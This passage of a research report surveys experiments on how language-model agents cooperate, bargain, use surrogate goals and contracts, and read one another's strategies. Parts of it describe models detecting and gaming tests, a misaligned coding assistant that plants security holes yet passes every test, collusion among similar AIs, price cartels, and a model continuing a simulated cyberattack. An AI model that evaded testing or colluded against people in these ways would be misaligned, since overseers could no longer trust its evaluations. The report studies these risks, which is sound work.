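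The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time. They did so in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas and 77% of games of Chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but a clash is disastrous for both. They also did poorly when their interests were aligned. In a stag hunt, both players do best if they cooperate, but each has a safe option that doesn't depend on the other. The models reached the better outcome 57% of the time.

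The models' choices depended heavily on how the game was presented. When the researchers added the payoffs as numbers, the models chose the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. When they removed the story and left only the payoffs, the models almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Letting players exchange messages sometimes made outcomes worse. In Chicken, it raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 26%, because a model that expected the other side to swerve often went straight ahead. Better information about what an opponent will do can therefore cause a conflict when both players act on it.

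Cobben and colleagues also checked for evaluation awareness by having another model search the reasoning of ten models for signs that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour. It found such signs in about 0.3% of cases. This method would miss any recognition that a model didn't write down.

### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

Several studies have found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperate less than ordinary ones. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared the two kinds in four model families, running each model 100 times on a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

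| Ordinary model and reasoning version | Cooperated without reasoning | Cooperated with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100% | 96% |

Defecting in a single round is the best choice for a purely selfish player, so the reasoning models may just have been solving the problem correctly. But over repeated rounds, selfishness reduced a group's earnings. Li and Shirado also had groups of four models play ten rounds of a public goods game, in which contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor with fewer points. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, against 740 for groups of only o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o members by free-riding on their contributions. A company choosing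 an agent would therefore have some reason to pick o1, even though everyone would do worse if every company did the same.

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so the researchers also tested GPT-4o on its own. In a one-round public goods game, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% when they made it work through 15 reasoning steps. This test isolates the effect of reasoning better, but GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". An instruction like that would probably reduce cooperation even without the extra reasoning.

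Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar gap in a 15-round game. In each round, seven copies of a model received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which grew by 60% and was then split equally. They could also join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average, compared with 13.7 for GPT-4o and 18.7 for Llama 3.3 70B.

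Within one reasoning model, o3-mini, though, more reasoning went with larger contributions. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Yet its earnings per round fell from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens, less than the 40 that each agent would have kept if nobody had contributed. Contributions increase the group's total tokens and rewards only move tokens between agents, so the loss probably came from more punishment, which took one token from the punisher and three from the target.

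*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents cooperate when they have no incentive to be selfish. Ten copies of a model each held different information and needed information from the others to finish tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and their instructions told them to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 still completed only 17% as many tasks as it would have with perfect play, while the less capable o3-mini managed 50%.

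To find out why, the researchers automated half of the exchange. When the system answered all requests, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it understood the task. When the system made the requests and o3 answered them, o3 reached only 15%. In its private reasoning, o3 often treated information as something to bargain with. A small bonus for sharing nearly tripled its output, but it still fell well short of the maximum.

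The automated test may exaggerate how much the models withheld. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, but it reached only 17% of the maximum when the system made the requests. The system asked every holder for every missing piece, so some agents may have struggled with the number of messages. Even so, Yadav and colleagues have good evidence that o3 sometimes bargained when there was nothing to bargain over. Capability barely predicted performance across the eight models they tested, though eight is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

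### Comparing model generations

The clearest improvements are in tasks where agents share a goal or have to notice that something is wrong. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues found that smaller models used up shared resources despite good intentions. In Anthropic's tests, newer models made better decisions when one of their sources was lying. As that source lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a decision that they could get right only if each revealed what it alone knew. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and no other model exceeded 36%. The agents in these groups had no conflict of interest, so this result doesn't show that Mythos 5 would be as open with a rival.

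Other failures change form. In Anthropic's computer-game project, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most of the clashes that older models had by hardly touching each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got its work accepted. A count of clashes would not distinguish cooperating from staying out of each other's way.

Results are much less consistent in games that reward selfishness. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most lasting ten rounds. Cooperation among OpenAI's "Mini" models fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 39% with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% with GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's "Flash" models, it rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 to 57% with Gemini 3. Anthropic's four leading models all cooperated about 70% of the time, and its cheaper Haiku models about 40%.

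OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, so the decline among small models may not hold for all of the company's models. The comparison is imperfect because Affonso tested most of the leading models only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting, while the smaller ones also played each other. The leading models played each combination of game and opponent only once.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9, then always defected in round 10, when the other player could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Gemini's last-round defection would help explain why it reached mutual cooperation in only 9% of the prisoner's dilemmas in *GT-HarmBench*, where every game had a single round. The newer Gemini models appear to cooperate mainly when they expect to meet the other player again. Such cooperation would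 offer little protection in a dispute that one side could end permanently.

Cobben and colleagues' results for OpenAI's larger models suggest that one company's models can get better at one kind of problem while getting worse at another. The figures are the share of scenarios in which a model reached the best joint outcome.

| Type of game | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination (both want to make the same choice) | 66% | 84% | 81% |
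| Chicken | 88% | 89% | 91% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 79% | 44% | 59% |
| Stag hunt | 72% | 55% | 31% |

The stag hunt is the most worrying row. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, even a selfish player should cooperate in a stag hunt if it trusts the other to do so. GPT-5.2 usually took the safe option even though it was playing a copy of itself. Fear that the other side won't cooperate also drives the security dilemma. Progress in models doesn't generally lead to this behavior, however, since the recent Gemini 3 Flash reached the best outcome in 85% of stag hunts.

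Some behaviour hardly changes between model generations. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeated an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment with newer models, which wrote strategies meant to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. Claude 4.6's aggressive strategies never cooperated with other aggressive ones and cooperated about 30% of the time with cooperative ones, much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's had.

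### Two readings of the trend

On the optimistic reading, conflicts caused by confusion disappear as agents become more capable. More capable agents notice that a rival is following contradictory orders, detect lies and find more valuable deals. The selfishness of some reasoning models seems to come from how their developers trained them, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating when it reasoned and a small bonus made o3 share far more. If so, developers can choose to build capable models that cooperate.

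On a pessimistic reading, capability helps mainly where agents' interests coincide. Where their interests conflict, stronger agents take more from weaker ones, some cooperate only while they can be punished, and some use force sooner. Competition may also favour these traits, because o1 did better than its more generous partners and the model trained for profit did better than larger general-purpose ones.

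These readings are compatible, and both fit the theory that better reasoning removes misunderstandings but does not change incentives. But the evidence for any overall trend in cooperation is weak. Each new generation of models differs from the last in training as well as capability, and Affonso found that the company behind a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. Cooperation seems to depend more on training than on capability.

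Results don't even carry over well between games. In Affonso's games, Claude models mostly kept cooperating even though the prompt told them the number of rounds. In Chupilkin's game, knowing the number of rounds led to war every time Claude Sonnet played. Affonso also found that a model's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was a weak predictor of how much it would demand in a negotiation. A falling cooperation rate in such games is therefore poor evidence that bargaining failures will become more common.

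There is better evidence that the ability to exploit a weaker opponent grows with capability, since it appears in studies with different games and models. But exploitation isn't the same as conflict, because a weak party that accepts a bad deal has still avoided a fight. A dispute between two strong agents that each expect the other to give in is more dangerous, but most of the evidence on bargaining and capability comes from unequal pairs. To study such disputes, researchers would need to make both sides more capable by the same amount while keeping their training for cooperation fixed, then count how often they fail to reach a deal that would have suited both.

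## Experiments with threats, binding contracts and agents that can inspect each other

The language models that fixed prices or fought simulated wars could make any promise or threat, but nothing forced them to carry it out. In other experiments, agents have some of the abilities that theorists expect of advanced AI. They can sign binding contracts, read each other's strategies or learn how similar they are. In some cases the model itself has the ability, while in others the experimenter has built it into the rules.

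### Redirecting a threat

Suppose Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about the business unless it leaves the local market. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) uses this example to explain surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that draws threats away from the things that matter to the agent's principal (the person it acts for). Bob could make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

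Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and earn Alice $300, and that the advertisements would cost Bob $500.

| | Bob's agent gives in | Bob's agent refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice threatens advertisements | Alice +300, Bob −300 | Alice −100, Bob −500 |
| Alice threatens to burn money | Alice +300, Bob −300 | Alice −100, Bob 0 |

If the agent gives in 60% of the time, Alice expects to gain 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 100 = $140 from either threat. Bob expects to lose $380 if she threatens the advertisements, but only $180 if she threatens to burn money. If the agent gives in only 20% of the time, Alice expects to lose $20 from either threat, so she makes neither. The same threats are worth making with the surrogate goal as without it, and they succeed equally often, so bargaining power is unchanged.

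Alice has no reason yet to prefer burning money. Bob could give her one by having the agent treat a threat to burn $95 exactly like a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. She would then save $5 whenever the agent refused, and both would gain.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that such changes can make conflict less harmful without requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. This is an advantage over the fairness rules that led Kokotajlo's two AGIs to war. Unlike a policy of refusing all threats, a surrogate goal doesn't make Alice worse off. But Alice must know about it before she makes her threat, and believe that the agent will respond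 as Bob says.

### Why cheap conflict may invite higher demands

The calculation above kept the agent's willingness to give in fixed, but Bob has a reason to make the agent tougher once its refusals no longer harm him. If the agent gives in to only 20% of threats to burn money but 60% of threats involving advertisements, Alice will make the second kind of threat, and the surrogate goal won't protect anyone.

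The temptation is easier to see when both sides make demands. In simulated conflict, another safe Pareto improvement, the parties bargain as they otherwise would but accept the result of a simulated war if they fail to agree. In the earlier dispute over 100 units, each side bound itself to demand 40 or 60, and a fight left each with 30. Suppose a simulated war uses up much less and leaves each with 45.

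| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A demands 40 | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A demands 60 | 60, 40 | simulated war: 45, 45 |

When a real war would follow, a party does better to demand 40 if it thinks the other will probably demand 60. With the simulation, demanding 60 is better whatever the other side does, so both demand it and get 45. Two cautious parties facing a real war would each have demanded 40 and got 50, so the simulation leaves them worse off by making conflict less harmful. This doesn't contradict the definition, which compares outcomes with the original demands held fixed, but it shows that the benefit can become a loss when demands change.

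The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that might prevent this. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not the other side joins the scheme. Foreknowledge independence is stricter, requiring the agent to make the demand it would have made had it known beforehand that the other side would not join. In the example, A could choose 60 because it expects a simulated war, then stick to 60 even if B opts out. That satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence, because A would have demanded 40 had it known the war would be real. The Center has not settled which condition an agent would need to meet before others agreed to take part.

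Adopting a surrogate goal early may discourage an agent from bargaining recklessly. An agent that already dislikes burned money as much as hostile advertisements has something to lose when it decides how tough to be. If it decides first and adds the goal afterwards, it can be reckless without harming itself. The goal therefore probably has to come before any other bargaining commitment.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises a post that lists other obstacles: the incentive to make higher demands, the wish to signal aggressiveness, and disagreement over which improvement to use. That disagreement could recreate the original bargaining problem. The agenda cites a 2024 proof by DiGiovanni and others that agents will each choose to take part under certain conditions, including that they commit independently and can verify exactly how each other's programs would have responded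 to different commitments. Nobody has shown that real AI systems could verify this.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can respond in the same way to ordinary and surrogate threats. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also has a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas, which the agent should ignore.

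They compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The model receives an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train the model further on examples, so that it answers a threat to burn money as it would answer the ordinary threat.
- **Three steps.** The model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. In a separate conversation, it rewrites any such threat as the ordinary one. In a third, it responds to the rewritten version.
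- **Three steps with trained translation.** This is the same procedure, except that the researchers fine-tune the model that does the rewriting.

To measure success, the researchers asked for 20 responses to each scenario and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one. They squared the difference between the two rates, so rates of 50% and 60% would give 0.1² = 0.01. They then averaged the squared differences over the scenarios and corrected for chance, because two samples of 20 will usually differ a little even when the underlying rates are identical. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

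Fine-tuning matched the responses best, followed closely by the three-step method, while prompting did much worse. The ranking was the same across the models tested, which dated from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. That model refused so many translation requests that the three-step method produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Training GPT-3.5 on its own earlier responses worked better than training it on responses from the stronger GPT-4.

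A surrogate goal should affect only how an agent responds to threats. Otherwise, an agent that cares about burned money might waste resources campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues checked for this with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model. Prompting changed them by a little over 5% when the model could reason first and by more than 10% when it couldn't, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on general ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores did not fall. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on such tests. The three-step method therefore seems the best choice overall, despite its slightly worse matching.

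The experimenters partly shaped how the models responded to threats. In early trials, some models never gave in, which would have made it trivial for them to treat two threats alike, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues rewrote the instructions until the models gave in to some threats and not others. The experiment shows that a model can treat two threats alike. Because the threatener was only a character in a story, it doesn't show that another agent would notice this, believe it and choose the harmless threat.

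### Contracts that the game enforces

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, let agents negotiate agreements that the game carried out. Two copies of a model each try to cross a board of 16 squares, most red or blue. Entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the neutral squares. A player who reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and otherwise scores nothing.

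Without contracts, the players could promise to pay for each other's moves. Suppose Red pays for Blue to cross a red square, and Blue promises to pay for Red to cross a blue one later. Once Blue is across, it must give up a chip worth 5 points to keep its promise. Players failed to make 32% of the promised payments on average, sometimes because they had run out of the right chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, a small open model.

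In the most successful kind of contract, the players agreed before the game began which squares each would pay for. Another language model turned their agreement into a short piece of structured data, which both players had to approve. The game transferred each chip automatically when a player moved onto a listed square. A player who couldn't pay scored zero.

With these contracts, the players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each needed the other's chips, both reached the goal 79% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract. When the contract was in ordinary language and a judge model interpreted it at each move, both reached the goal 46% of the time. The players seem to have relied too much on these ordinary-language contracts. On these boards, both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 of the two squares each player needed help with. But players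 with an ordinary-language contract proposed fewer than half as many further trades, and when they turned one down, they usually said that the contract already covered them.

Contracts were less useful to a player that didn't need help. On boards where Red could finish alone but Blue couldn't, the automatic contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. A more capable Red would probably have asked for something in return. Wyse and colleagues also tried contracts that transferred points at the end of the game. Under these, the stronger player gained an average of 7.4 points from the deal when it made take-it-or-leave-it offers. The samples are small, since five of the six models played each board only once under each kind of contract.

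The models negotiated the terms themselves and agreed on a contract 86% of the time, but their ability to commit came entirely from the game. Real agents would need an enforcer they both trusted, or software that neither could alter later.

The game also leaves out the dangerous form of commitment, in which players separately bind themselves to incompatible demands. They can't do this because a contract takes effect only after both players approve the same text. To study a commitment race with this game, researchers would have to let each player commit to a demand without the other's approval before the talks began.

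### Reading an opponent's strategy

Human programmers have found program equilibrium hard to achieve. In a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the three best entries ignored it and played at random (Glass, 2026, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*). Language models are much better at reading code, so they might make program equilibrium practical.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could predict a strategy's behaviour from its code. They showed models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. It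 was evidently following the logic and not just recognising labels like "tit for tat".

The question tests less than a bargaining agent needs to know. Tit for tat and a program that always cooperates behave identically towards an unconditional cooperator, so a model could score perfectly without being able to tell which one it could exploit. Models also did significantly worse on programs that involved randomness, and someone who wanted to hide a program's strategy could easily add some.

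Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the open model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and between matches each agent could see its opponent's previous code and rewrite its own. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more and wrote some misleading programs, but did not do much better than their opponents.

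The programs inspected each other's code most in the first match, then much less. Agents increasingly relied on what the opponent had done before, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple programs resembling tit for tat. That is sensible when there are ten matches, because a bad first match does little harm. The games show that models can write programs that read and respond to code, but they provide little evidence about whether this would work in a one-time confrontation.

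Glass replaced code with strategies in plain English. In each round, one player either splits a sum equally with the other or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided which choice the first player's strategy required. Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, won a tournament of nine strategies. Always sharing came second to last, and always keeping the whole sum came last. The payoffs favour this result, since a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one.

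In Glass's tournament, two of the more elaborate strategies took everything from each other, although both were meant to support cooperation. One refuses to share with players who are too generous, because such players subsidise selfish ones. The other refuses to share with anyone who would take from a generous player. They clashed because each could read the other's rule perfectly. Kokotajlo's example of AGIs with different definitions of bullying works the same way. The tournament shows that transparency can't reconcile such rules, though it doesn't show that models would choose them.

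The model acting as judge also made every strategy binding, since no player could publish one document and follow another. When two copies of Mirror meet, the rule allows either both to share or both to take, and the judge chose sharing. DupocBot needs Löb's theorem to reach the same result. Without a common judge, two AI systems might interpret the same sentence differently.

### Predicting an agent like oneself

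An agent can sometimes predict another because they think alike. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such similarity should affect a player's choice. Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, so it recommends defecting, because one player's choice can't affect the other's. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it. If two players nearly always choose alike, one player's cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate too.

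Many models used the similarity score to calculate which choice had the higher expected payoff. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0. If the other player makes the same choice with probability p and otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2p on average and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when p is above one half. Kundu and colleagues derive the same threshold for their version of the game.

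Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often treating the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then stopped cooperating altogether as the score rose further. These differences are large, though smaller ones would mean little with only ten samples for each decision.

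The same reasoning could prevent some clashes over demands. In the dispute over 100 units with a real war, two agents that expect to choose alike would each get 50 if both demanded 40, but only 30 if both demanded 60, so they would demand 40. This reasoning is much less useful between agents that have little in common, or in larger groups. Kundu and colleagues found that similarity rarely produced cooperation in a game with more than two players.

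The models were also poor at judging whether a similarity score was relevant. The researchers told them that the score came from one of ten sources, including moral dilemmas, personality tests and random coin tosses, but the source made little difference. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised that agreement on coin tosses was irrelevant, and even they sometimes cooperated when that agreement was 100%. An opponent could therefore exploit most of these models by inventing a high score. When models read another model's reasoning and judged how similar the two of them were, they tended to rate the similarity highly, even on a difficult exam where their answers rarely agreed.

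In this experiment the researchers supplied a numerical prediction, and the models formed a view about how to use it. That view may change with capability. Philosophers study this question through Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. An accurate predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would leave the second box. Oesterheld and others built a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems to test how models reason about decisions that others have predicted. Kundu and colleagues credit them with first finding that more capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory, and report that Anthropic found the same trend in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

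If the trend continues, similar advanced systems may cooperate where causal reasoners would not. But a favourable attitude to a theory doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it, and developers could train a model towards either view. Cooperation between similar AIs could also mean collusion against people.

### Whether a model would choose these remedies for itself

The models in these experiments used whatever remedy the researchers gave them, but an advanced system might decide for itself what to be bound by. The three-step method for surrogate goals looks especially vulnerable to this, because it works only if the model that answers the threat is never told that the threat was only to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues kept the steps apart partly because a model told that no real harm would follow might be less willing to give in. A capable agent in charge of its own software would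 know that no real harm would follow, and once threatened, it would have a reason to switch the translation off. If Alice foresaw that, she would go back to threatening the advertisements.

Fine-tuning might last longer. An agent that really disliked money being burned would have no obvious reason to want to stop disliking it. But the experiment trained GPT-3.5 to give matching answers and didn't establish that it cared about the money, which a sceptical threatener would want to know.

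The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks AI systems that could cause a catastrophe will probably also be clever enough to adopt safe Pareto improvements on their own. But it worries that earlier systems, or the people in charge of them, will make this impossible by committing themselves too hastily. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

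The Center's 2026 agenda therefore proposes tests for behaviour and reasoning that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. Some check whether a model recommends an irreversible demand, for example, or fails to suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one is clearly advisable. Others check whether it understands the definition, reasons correctly about the other side's incentives, knows which questions experts still dispute, and gathers relevant information before a high-stakes commitment. The Center plans to begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to start this work and what should count as a clear failure.

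The agenda reports anecdotally that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about these improvements, even with substantial background material, though they help with some tasks. This is weak evidence because it includes no success rate or comparison between models. Greater capability may also remove this weakness quickly, and models that now struggle with the definition may soon be able to find errors in the proofs.

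Failures to look for alternatives before making a commitment could last longer than failures of understanding, because they may reflect a habit from training. The incentive problems could last even longer. An agent might fully understand a safe Pareto improvement and still decline it, because it correctly expects the other side to demand more once conflict is less damaging.

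## What game experiments can show about systems that do not yet exist

The models in these experiments will soon be out of date, and none is the kind of advanced AI system this report considers. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli, an associate director there, argues that the experiments' results are a poor basis for forecasts because the games are too simple, the agents' choices depend on wording and on games in their training data, current agents pursue goals only weakly, and models may detect that they are in a test. Tilli still thinks failures to cooperate could be catastrophic, even among well-intentioned AI agents.

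### Simple games and complicated ones

A simple game such as the prisoner's dilemma is easy to score because an agent either cooperates or defects, and a researcher only has to count the choices. Real bargaining has many issues, long exchanges and options that nobody listed beforehand, so it isn't clear that researchers can learn much about it from those counts.

More realistic games have a different problem. Suppose two agents exchange messages for a week but fail to agree on how to divide twenty contracts. They may have been unwilling to compromise, or they may have lost track of what each contract was worth. The failure rate therefore reflects the agents' reasoning ability as well as their willingness to compromise, and reasoning ability will improve in future systems.

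In *Game-theoretic LLM*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) found this sort of error in models that included GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the models on ten standard games in which both players know all the payoffs, five with simultaneous moves and five in which the players take turns, and on negotiations in which each side's valuations were private. The models often strayed from rational play, and more so as the payoff tables grew or the sequences of moves got longer. Researchers can sometimes separate the two causes, as Yadav and colleagues did by automating half of an exchange, but this gets harder as experiments become more realistic.

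### Wording and familiar games

In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) measured how much the story around a game affects the models' choices. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play four games built from the same four payoffs. The table shows what a player earns.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only this player cooperates | Only this player defects | Both defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
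| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Snowdrift (another name for Chicken) | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Prisoner's delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Defecting always earns more points in the prisoner's dilemma, as cooperating does in the prisoner's delight. In the other two games, the better choice depends on what the other player does. Lorè and Heydari set each game in five stories: a summit between heads of state, a meeting of chief executives, a conference on environmental rules, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends seeking a compromise. They ran each of the 20 combinations 300 times per model. The story doesn't change the payoffs, so a player who cared only about points would ignore it.

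GPT-4 did not ignore it. When the players were friends, it cooperated every time in all four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the other stories it mostly cooperated in the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight and mostly defected in the other two. Lorè and Heydari also calculated how much each game and each story helped to predict a model's choices. On average, the game mattered about three times as much as the story for GPT-4, and for GPT-3.5 it was the other way round. (GPT-3.5 mostly defected whatever the game or story, so neither predicted much.)

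The change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 suggests that better models respond more to incentives. But framing still had a large effect in 2026, when Cobben and colleagues found that models almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma when the story around it was removed. If a model cooperates because the prompt mentions friends, that is little evidence that it would cooperate in a dispute between two hostile governments.

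Models' familiarity with well-known games causes a related problem. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain its choices, it tended to mistake every other game for the prisoner's dilemma. In one stag hunt, it called the game a "classic example of the prisoner's dilemma" but cooperated, in the stated hope that an equally clever opponent would see the mutual benefit. Hua and colleagues found that models played worse when the payoff numbers changed, even if the solution stayed the same. In the table's prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting is still the better choice if the 10 is lowered to 9, so a player that understood the game would not change its answer, but one repeating a remembered discussion might. Chupilkin's agents seem to have made that kind of mistake when they applied backward induction to a game it didn't fit.

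### Cooperation by mistake

Tilli's third objection is that an agent has to be reasonably good at pursuing a goal before its cooperation means anything. In Lorè and Heydari's experiments, GPT-3.5, playing the snowdrift game as a chief executive, correctly listed 10 points as the reward for defecting against a cooperator. It then called 5 points each the best possible result, and cooperated. Llama 2 made the same mistake in a prisoner's dilemma between friends. Someone who recorded only the choices would count both models as cooperative, but a later model that compared the payoffs correctly would lose this reason to cooperate.

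Mistakes can also make a model look less cooperative than it is. GPT-3.5 often defected in the prisoner's delight, where defecting gains nothing, and in one explanation it treated 2 points as more than 3. Better arithmetic would make that model more cooperative. These explanations are anecdotes, and in the main experiment the models had to answer almost immediately, without working through the payoffs. Still, they show that a cooperation rate can overstate or understate how cooperative a model is. Overstating it is probably more harmful, because it may lead a company to give an agent more power.

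Incompetence may also be easy to remove. Hua and colleagues wrote procedures that lead a model through standard steps, such as checking whether one action is best whatever the other player does, reasoning backwards from the end of the game, and updating beliefs about the other side after each offer. The models played much better with these procedures and were harder to exploit in negotiations. A company could add similar procedures to an agent already in use, which might make it less cooperative without any change to the underlying model.

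The same procedures could help identify cooperation by mistake. A researcher could run a game with and without them. If cooperation disappears once the model works through the payoffs, misunderstanding was probably the cause. The procedures would have to be neutral, though, unlike the self-interested reasoning step that GPT-4o wrote for Li and Shirado.

Tilli says that current agents are not very strategic, citing Hua and colleagues, whose models date from 2024. This is less true of the leading models of 2026. Payne's simulated leaders made detailed predictions about their opponents, and Anthropic's sellers organised a cartel within a few rounds. Outside games, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often continued a simulated cyberattack even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

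So the objection is weaker than it was, but a bargaining agent needs more than persistence at a task. It also has to work out what the other side will do and apply the right argument to an unfamiliar situation, which recent models still do unreliably. A 2026 model that defects is fairly likely to be pursuing its goal, but if it cooperates in an unfamiliar game, a researcher still has to check that it understood the payoffs.

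### Models that suspect a test

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much depends on whether a model can recognise a test. A company has built a coding assistant and thinks it is equally likely to be aligned, with the goal of writing secure code, or misaligned. A misaligned assistant plants a security hole in 1% of its tasks. The company runs 1,000 tests and finds no holes. A misaligned assistant would pass them all with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so the company seems to have excellent evidence that its assistant is safe.

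This calculation assumes the assistant behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. If a misaligned assistant can always recognise a test, it will pass all 1,000, just as an aligned one would, so the results leave the company at even odds, where it started.

This can happen even if the AI is not cunning. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers wanted to keep simulated organisms from replicating quickly, and checked for rapid replication in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others.

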